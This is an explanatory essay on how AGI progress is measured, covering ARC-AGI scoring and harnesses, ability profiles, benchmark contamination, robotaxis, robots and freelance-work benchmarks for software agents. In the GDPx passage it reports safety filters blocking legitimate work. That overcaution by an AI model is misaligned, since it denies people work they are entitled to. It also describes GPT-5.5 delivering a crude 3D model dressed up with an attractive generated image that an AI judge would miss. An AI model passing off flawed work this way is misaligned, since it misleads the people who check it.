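AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests, and its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% by brute force, with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores stayed low until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Language models grew enormously in those years, but models that answer without working through the problem first still do badly. Models that reason at length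 before answering made the breakthrough. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% at the end of 2024, and The Decoder reports 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

In 2023, progress on these tests from training larger networks on more text had more or less stalled. Extrapolating the scores to all current methods would have been a mistake, because those methods also include reinforcement learning, which developers soon used to train models to reason.

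The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its rules combine several steps, and people need about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. In December 2025, the foundation put the best commercial model at 37.6%. Seven months later, Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of its tasks, meaning that each task was solved by someone but not by everyone, according to notes from AI Engineer on a 2025 talk by Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. More than 400 untrained people tried ARC-AGI-2, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. If ten people try each task and exactly two solve it, people can solve 100% of the tasks, but the average person solves only 20%.

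### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting, without instructions, then plan a way through several levels that get harder.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and any resemblance to existing games. They considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also made most of the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

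Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and only games that at least two of them finished could go into the test. For many games, six or more of the ten did. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they needed, and uses the action count of someone near the middle as the human baseline. The baseline therefore doesn't represent everyone who tried the game.

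A system's score on a level depends on how its actions compare with that baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

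These rules make low scores hard to interpret. A model could score 7.8% by finishing every game with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, or by getting only slightly past the first level of each game at the human pace. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, takes the 7.8% score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to mean that it solved fewer than one in ten games, but the score alone doesn't show this.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, measured against the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to the player near the middle, and its revised paper in April gave the best launch score as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as the baseline player, would score about 0.7%, so the best models had hardly got past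 the first levels.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model during a test. Here, the harness controls what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve that hidden reasoning and to condense the history when it gets long.

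OpenAI had already argued for this arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison between companies needs the same setup for everyone, with no provider-specific settings.

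*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for both harnesses at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning makes hardly any difference with the adapter. It mostly helps in the Standard harness, but even at maximum effort Astra scores 34 points lower there than it does with the adapter and no extra reasoning. This suggests that Astra struggled in the Standard harness mainly because it lost track of its earlier conclusions, rather than because it couldn't reach them.

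The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that other developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That matters much more for ranking companies than for finding out what Astra can do.

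A harness can also contain a strategy for particular games, which would be a more serious problem. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while studying three public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game outside those three, but stayed at 0% on a different game. OpenAI's adapter manages memory in any long task, so its benefit is less likely to be limited to games like these.

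### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Astra wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, recording object positions, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned.

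The result is especially informative because Chollet said in advance how he would interpret it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his view that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. ARC Prize accordingly calls Astra a major advance, but says it warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

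The test also measures efficiency only in actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't count. Astra needed less experience than people to learn the games, but its 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

When Chollet announced o3's result in December 2024, he suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize's practice of replacing each solved test with a new one follows from this idea, and its paper calls the gap between AI and people a "moving target". The criterion has stayed the same as the tests have changed, and no single test has to be conclusive, though critics might see the replacements as moving the goalposts.

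The rule is weak because it depends on how inventive the test designers are. They may miss a gap that exists, or keep finding small ones that hardly matter. How long each test lasts is a more useful measure. After publication, systems took about five years to score near 90% on ARC-AGI-1, about sixteen months on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3 if the adapter counts.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Ordinary people can't do either in a 20-minute session. If the next test drops the requirement that people find it easy, that would suggest puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI are running out. Chollet's condition would still not be met while robots struggle with household jobs that most people find easy.

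### Scoring a profile of abilities

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme rates a system's breadth of abilities and its performance separately. Performance levels range from "emerging" (roughly equal to an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). The scheme classed AlphaGo as narrow, with performance near the top of the scale. It classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general, but only at the emerging level.

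This separation is useful because a single score can hide the difference between a system that excels at a few tasks and one that is mediocre at many. But the scheme doesn't specify which tasks to test. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues, goes further, because its tests would show where a system falls within the human range on each of ten faculties.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, reports scores on a test of ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of research on mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests of each ability, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

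| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, so it could solve hard problems but not learn steadily from experience as an employee does. It also got no marks for adaptation, a part of reasoning that involves inferring an unstated rule from feedback. A year later, Astra made very similar inferences in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so GPT-5's profile probably no longer describes the best systems.

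Testing details can change such a profile considerably. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but whoever applies it still chooses how to adapt the tests, how to weight each ability and what memory a system may use. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the choice of memory can matter.

"Human level" also means something different in each approach. The Levels of AGI scheme compares systems with skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues with a cross-section of adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult. ARC Prize's baseline comes from people who completed the level. A system could easily be above human level by one standard and below it by another.

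### How the choice of average changes the distance

Turning a profile into a single score requires a decision about whether strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth. The usual averages give very different results:

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (9 × 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.82.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root: (0.9⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) = 0.72.
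- The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals: 10 ÷ (9/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.50.

The system is therefore 18, 28 or 50 points short of a perfect score, depending only on the average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean used by Hendrycks and colleagues is too generous, because excellent mathematics can't make up for having no long-term memory. All three averages belong to one family, where *n* is the number of abilities and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores:

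average = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the more a weak ability pulls down the result. Fourati takes the average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

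The objection to the arithmetic mean is reasonable, but the geometric mean depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% of full marks would raise it to about 39%, although no memory test is precise enough to distinguish those two values.

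The choice of average also affects how fast progress appears. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30% and its other scores stayed the same, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A chart of the geometric mean could show years of stagnation and then a sudden leap, even if developers improved the weak ability gradually.

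Fourati defends GPT-5's lower score, 24% rather than 58%, by pointing out that versions of the model got 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to 24%. But ARC-AGI-2 results and the 24% score measure different things, so their closeness is little support for the lower score. Within a year, other models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

The best choice of average depends on how tasks combine abilities. If each task needs just one of the ten abilities, picked at random, and each score is the chance of success, the system in the example succeeds 82% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. If every task needs all ten, and failures are independent, it succeeds about 4% of the time (0.9⁹ × 0.1), much less than any of the three averages. Real jobs fall between these cases, and nobody has measured where. Until somebody does, publishing all ten scores is more honest than publishing any average.

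### When developers train for the test

The most serious objection to all these tests is that developers may train for them. ARC Prize's paper describes how a company could do this without seeing the hidden puzzles. The company has a model generate millions of similar puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles are then familiar to the model, even though the training data contained no exact copies.

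ARC Prize believes this has happened with both of its earlier tests, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours they stand for in ARC puzzles, although its instructions didn't mention ARC or explain the numbers. This is good evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score.

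A narrow system can also do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, and training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. These are the company's own figures, and public puzzles may be easier than hidden ones. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questioned whether o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 was evidence of intelligence or showed that the benchmark was a poor test of it.

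A high score is therefore evidence of generality only if nobody prepared the system for the test. ARC Prize tries to ensure this by keeping most games secret and leaving systems designed for its games off the official leaderboard. But it can't inspect a company's training data. Developers had been able to study a preview of ARC-AGI-3 since July 2025 and could have made thousands of similar games to train on. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's rise came from such practice.

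The first results on a completely new test would help to settle this, because developers would have had no time to prepare for it. If Astra or its successors immediately do well on unfamiliar kinds of game, practice on ARC-like material can't be the main explanation. If they start near zero again, much of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 was probably specific to its format.

### Closed tasks and missing bodies

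ARC-AGI-3 may also leave out too much of what makes real work difficult. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* defends the games as a minimal combination of the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that real tasks also demand. Failure on the games is more informative than success. A system that can't learn a simple game is unlikely to cope with an unfamiliar job, but one that can may still struggle, because a real job may also depend on changing goals, other people and results that take months to appear.

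None of these tests involves physical action. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. They did this to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. This is sensible for a system that works only with text and images, but it doesn't fully separate mind from body, since a person controlling a robot can often succeed where the robot's own policy fails.

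*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing a generality score in which perception and movement count for half and four kinds of reasoning share the other half. A system that reasons perfectly but can't act physically would score 50%. It would score 80% if all five areas counted equally, and 100% if the test left out physical skill. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still differ by 50 points on the score, if one thinks robots are the right measure of progress and the other thinks intellectual work is.

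### Astra and the other proposed tests

After Astra's release, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. It therefore compares Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed over the decades, and notes that none of the tests is generally accepted.

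The proposed tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The society concludes that Astra has strong results on several proposed aspects of general intelligence, but nobody has tested it directly on others.

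Astra has a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but still fails many tasks in some other tests. OpenAI itself reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These percentages don't share a common scale, so they can't show that Astra is worse at using a computer than at mathematics.

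The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Days after the claims about AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. If general intelligence means a single system that can do most intellectual tasks, the combined best results of several models don't demonstrate it.

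OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and its own test, GDPval, uses realistic work tasks. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for Astra.

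## What deployed recommenders, vehicles, robots and software agents show

Deployment tests things that laboratory scores mostly leave out, such as whether a system can handle rare cases, stay reliable for months, and do work that is worth its cost. A taxi service, for example, has to keep running through roadworks and power cuts. But deployment can also obscure how capable a system is, because companies choose where their systems operate, people may be helping out of sight, and customers can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

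### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of film ratings 10% more accurate. Contestants got about 100 million past ratings, from one to five stars. As *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains, they had to predict 2.8 million more, knowing only the customer, title and date. Netflix split these at random into a quiz set and a test set, and didn't tell contestants which ratings were in which. Teams could submit predictions once a day and see their quiz score, but the test score decided the prize, so adjusting a system to raise its quiz score did little to help a team win.

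The score was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings. If a system predicts 3.5, 4 and 2 stars for films that a customer rated 4, 4 and 1, the errors are 0.5, 0 and 1, and the score is √(1.25 ÷ 3), or about 0.65. Netflix's own system scored about 0.95, so the target was about 0.86.

A team made up of several former rivals reached the target in 2009 with a blend of hundreds of models. Netflix never used the full blend, explaining in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2012) that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. But it used two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest, which together scored 0.88. According to Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, engineers first had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and a constant flow of new ones. The two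 algorithms gave Netflix about three-quarters of the winning improvement, and getting the rest would have meant running hundreds of models.

Netflix was also becoming a streaming service. When it rented out DVDs by mail, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. Streaming gave it direct records of viewing, so predicting stars mattered much less. Netflix lost interest in the benchmark while scores on it were still improving, so the contest is not evidence that learning methods had reached a limit.

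### Small gains for very large audiences

When Netflix later tried deep learning, the networks did much better than older methods only after engineers gave them many more types of data. Better scores on old logs also didn't reliably lead to better results with customers. Companies therefore run live trials, showing the new system to a random group of users and the old one to everyone else. Hardly any other evidence about machine learning establishes cause and effect for so many people. But the companies run these trials themselves and choose which results to publish.

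The published gains from new recommender models look small. In 2025 the Chinese video platform Kuaishou reported that OneRec, a single generative model, had replaced a chain of separate ranking programs for about a quarter of requests. It raised time spent in the main app by 0.54% and in a lighter version by 1.24%, at about a tenth of the older chain's running cost. Meta said the same year that a new advertising model had produced roughly 5% more conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. LinkedIn reported in 2026 that its new feed ranker increased time spent by 2.1%.

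A rise of half a percent can still be very valuable. If 400 million people each spend two hours a day in an app, a 0.54% rise adds 39 seconds per person, or more than 4 million hours a day in total. But the rise is weak evidence of how much further the methods could go, because the baseline was a system that engineers had already refined for years, and nobody can spend twice as long in an app that already fills their free time.

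### From a desert race to robotaxis

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited teams to race driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours. In 2007 six vehicles completed a mock-urban course with traffic and junctions on a disused air base. Google started its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009.

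Rapid progress in self-driving encouraged bold forecasts. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither forecast came true. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the general public only in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. The forecasters had extrapolated from ordinary driving, but a driverless taxi also has to handle events that happen once in a million miles.

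Waymo's driverless service has grown quickly since then. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. The service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. Both rides and miles doubled about every five months. This pace depended on how quickly Waymo bought cars and got permission to run them, as well as on how well they drove. It therefore isn't comparable with METR's estimate of 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla, which measured distance between takeovers. Baidu's Apollo Go in China, by its own count, reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025.

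Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers in the same areas, counting all crashes regardless of fault. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The Waymo safety dashboard gives the 94% as 47 fewer crashes, which means Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. Because three is a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. That is still a very good record, though the analysis is the company's own. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review, that it includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that federal authorities receive the crash data.

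Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of a fleet driving *m* million miles without a death is e^(−0.0109*m*). That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so even 220 million miles without a death would not be enough.

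### General driving ability or a well-prepared route

Waymo's success may owe more to preparation than to learning. The cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz, and they carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras. About 90% of the miles in Waymo's analysis come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, where snow is rarely a problem. Remote staff also answer questions when a car's software can't determine what to do.

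Waymo's reliance on remote workers became visible in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived together that staff couldn't keep up, and cars stopped in the street. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise lost its California permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. GM stopped funding the service a year later.

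The other reading is that the cars have learned a general driving skill. Maps show lanes and kerbs but not people stepping into the road, so maps alone can't explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians. Memorising Phoenix can't explain the results either, because the company uses the same driving system in Austin and Atlanta, where it has driven far less.

The second reading seems right about driving within mapped cities, and the first about driving elsewhere. Laser scanners shouldn't count against the methods, since a system that drives well with better sensors is still driving well. Maps are different because they supply part of the solution in advance, and Chollet would count them among the priors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving comes closer to a test without maps. It relies on cameras, needs no detailed maps and works on most American roads, but the version that owners use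 still needs a person watching.

Waymo could help show whether its cars' driving ability is general by publishing how much mapping, new training data and remote help each additional city needs. If those amounts fall steeply from one city to the next, the ability is general, but if Atlanta took as much work as Phoenix, Waymo has repeated the same local success several times.

### Robots at work and at home

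The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024. They work unaided for long periods, but most of them repeat programmed movements on parts that arrive in a known position, so their engineering success is hardly a test of current learning methods. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025, but much of that fleet also works in a controlled setting, moving shelves and carts around floors designed for the robots.

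Handling varied objects is a better test. Amazon engineers reported in 2025 that robot arms had put more than 500,000 items into crowded fabric shelves in a working warehouse, about as fast as people do. The company says this kind of robot, which has a sense of touch, can handle roughly three-quarters of the types of item it stocks and calls on a person for the rest. That is a very good way to deploy an imperfect robot, but the count of items moved leaves out the types that people have to handle.

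Humanoid robots have much less of a record. The company Figure says that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina during 2025. Its target was no human interventions per shift, which doesn't show how many there were. Even at 99% success per part, the robots would have misplaced more than 900. They also did only one task, repeated all day at one station.

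Robot vacuum cleaners are the one great success among home robots, and they avoid nearly everything that makes housework hard by staying on the floor and picking up only dirt. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. A person in a headset was controlling it throughout, so machine learning can't explain the slowness.

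Generalist AI announced 99% success on selected tasks in April 2026, which suggests that the learned components are improving faster than the products. But companies publish videos and totals much more readily than logs of human interventions. The most useful figure would be hours of work between interventions, counted by the customer at a site the developers had never visited.

### Freelance jobs for software agents

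Software agents, language models that carry out tasks with programs and files, can be tested on paid work without special hardware. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the agent gets the original brief and files, and reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200.

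When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent passed six projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 38 (15.8%) less than a year later. Agents also now get a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. Some of the rise may come from these changes rather than from the model itself.

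Whether a 15.8% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a freelancer needs one hour to inspect an agent's attempt and 11.5 hours to do the job if the attempt fails. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first takes 12.2 hours on average, which is longer than doing the job without it. At 15.8% it takes 10.7 hours, a saving of about 7%. The agent starts to save time in this example at a success rate just under 9%, so a modest rise in the score was enough to make it slightly useful.

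Automated checking can't yet replace that hour. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human reviewers on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture of it made by an image generator. A judge that checked only the picture would have missed the flaws in the model. Deployed agents that check their own work face the same risk.

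The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people needed for a job increased, which is evidence against applying METR's time horizons to all remote work. Current agents can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that takes a person hours.

### Why one test gives 85% and another 6%

GPT-5.5 scores much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work, than on the RLI. For GDPval, OpenAI took tasks from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had experts compare the model's results with a person's. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's work was as good or better on 84.9% of tasks. The same model passed 6.3% of the RLI projects. Both tests count a tie as a success, so the treatment of ties doesn't explain the gap.

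GDPval and RLI set different tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that GDPval gives detailed instructions for self-contained jobs, whereas freelance clients leave a lot unsaid. RLI also includes far more animation, audio and 3D design. Neither test comes close to covering a whole job, and RLI leaves out any project that involves dealing with the client directly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) expects progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but argues that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a profession.

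Training on similar material may also have inflated scores on GDPval's public tasks. Mercor, which sells expert-made data and tests to AI developers, wrote new tasks for the same 44 occupations and kept them private. Of the five models it lists, Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks, 78.6%, and the highest on the private ones, 65.3%. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%. Harder tasks would lower every score, but Fable 5's move from last to first suggests that some developers had trained their models on material much like the public set. However, Mercor has a commercial interest in private tests.

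OpenAI has since moved to an internal GDPval v2 with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this version. That gain is hard to interpret without knowing the predecessor's score.

Agents score lower on harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models in eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. Every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the results. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, cost about $51 per task, or roughly $430 per success. Safety filters lowered its score by blocking legitimate work, and GPT-6 Astra would have come first without the three fields where the filters interfered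 most. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, though two of the six lead its Capabilities Index.

Despite these failures, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found mostly broad, continuous improvement in AI output on text-based tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of that output on over 6,000 tasks. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it left out the 3D models and audio files that cause trouble in RLI.

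### More code, not many more releases

Agents have been in real use longest in programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. They compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) puts the rise in releases at 20%, compared with 741% more code written. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use didn't rise.

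Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's effect on commits. Matching them with similar developers reduces this problem but can't rule it out. This timing is less likely to explain the gap between commits and releases, because it would inflate both figures.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people in the chain. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of the standard economic formula shows how strong this effect is:

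output = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of coding and H is the amount of human work on everything else, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are invented for the example. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by 24%. With unlimited coding, output would rise by 26%. If coding rose by 180% and people also did 20% more of their own work, output would rise by 47%.

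The effect is smaller still when averaged over all programmers, including those who barely use the tools. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised code contributions by 3.6%. The estimate covers an earlier generation of the tools.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is also shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The fixed set of RLI projects will therefore gradually become outdated.

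### Where the shortfalls come from

The remote-control test for robots also works more widely: would the job get done if a person took the system's place?

Professionals completed every RLI project from the same brief and files that the agents received, so the agents failed because they lacked the ability. That lack could come from the learning method or from what developers trained it on. Scores rose more than sixfold within a year. A better setup helped, but a rise that large makes it unlikely that the methods had reached their limit at 2.5%.

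The opposite is true of software releases. If a fast human programmer replaced the agent, the same code would pile up waiting for the same reviewers. Better models would help only by taking over some of the reviewing and deciding, and people would have to trust them to do it. Even that won't increase total use if nobody wants to use more apps.

Hardware is clearly part of the problem for home robots, as NEO's five minutes at the dishwasher show. Poor hardware also makes good demonstrations harder to collect, which contributes to the shortage of data. The Amazon arms suggest that when a company designs the hand, the sensors and the workplace around one job, the learned part of the system is good enough for most items.

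A person could easily drive a Waymo car out of its mapped area, so the car's hardware doesn't confine it there. Outsiders can't tell whether the software isn't ready to leave that area or the company and its regulators don't want to test it on public roads elsewhere. A crash can injure someone, and the company can lose its permit, as Cruise did, so a cautious operator will keep a system well within its abilities. A recommender's mistakes do much less harm, so its operator has less reason to be cautious.

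## What researchers and forecasters say when asked

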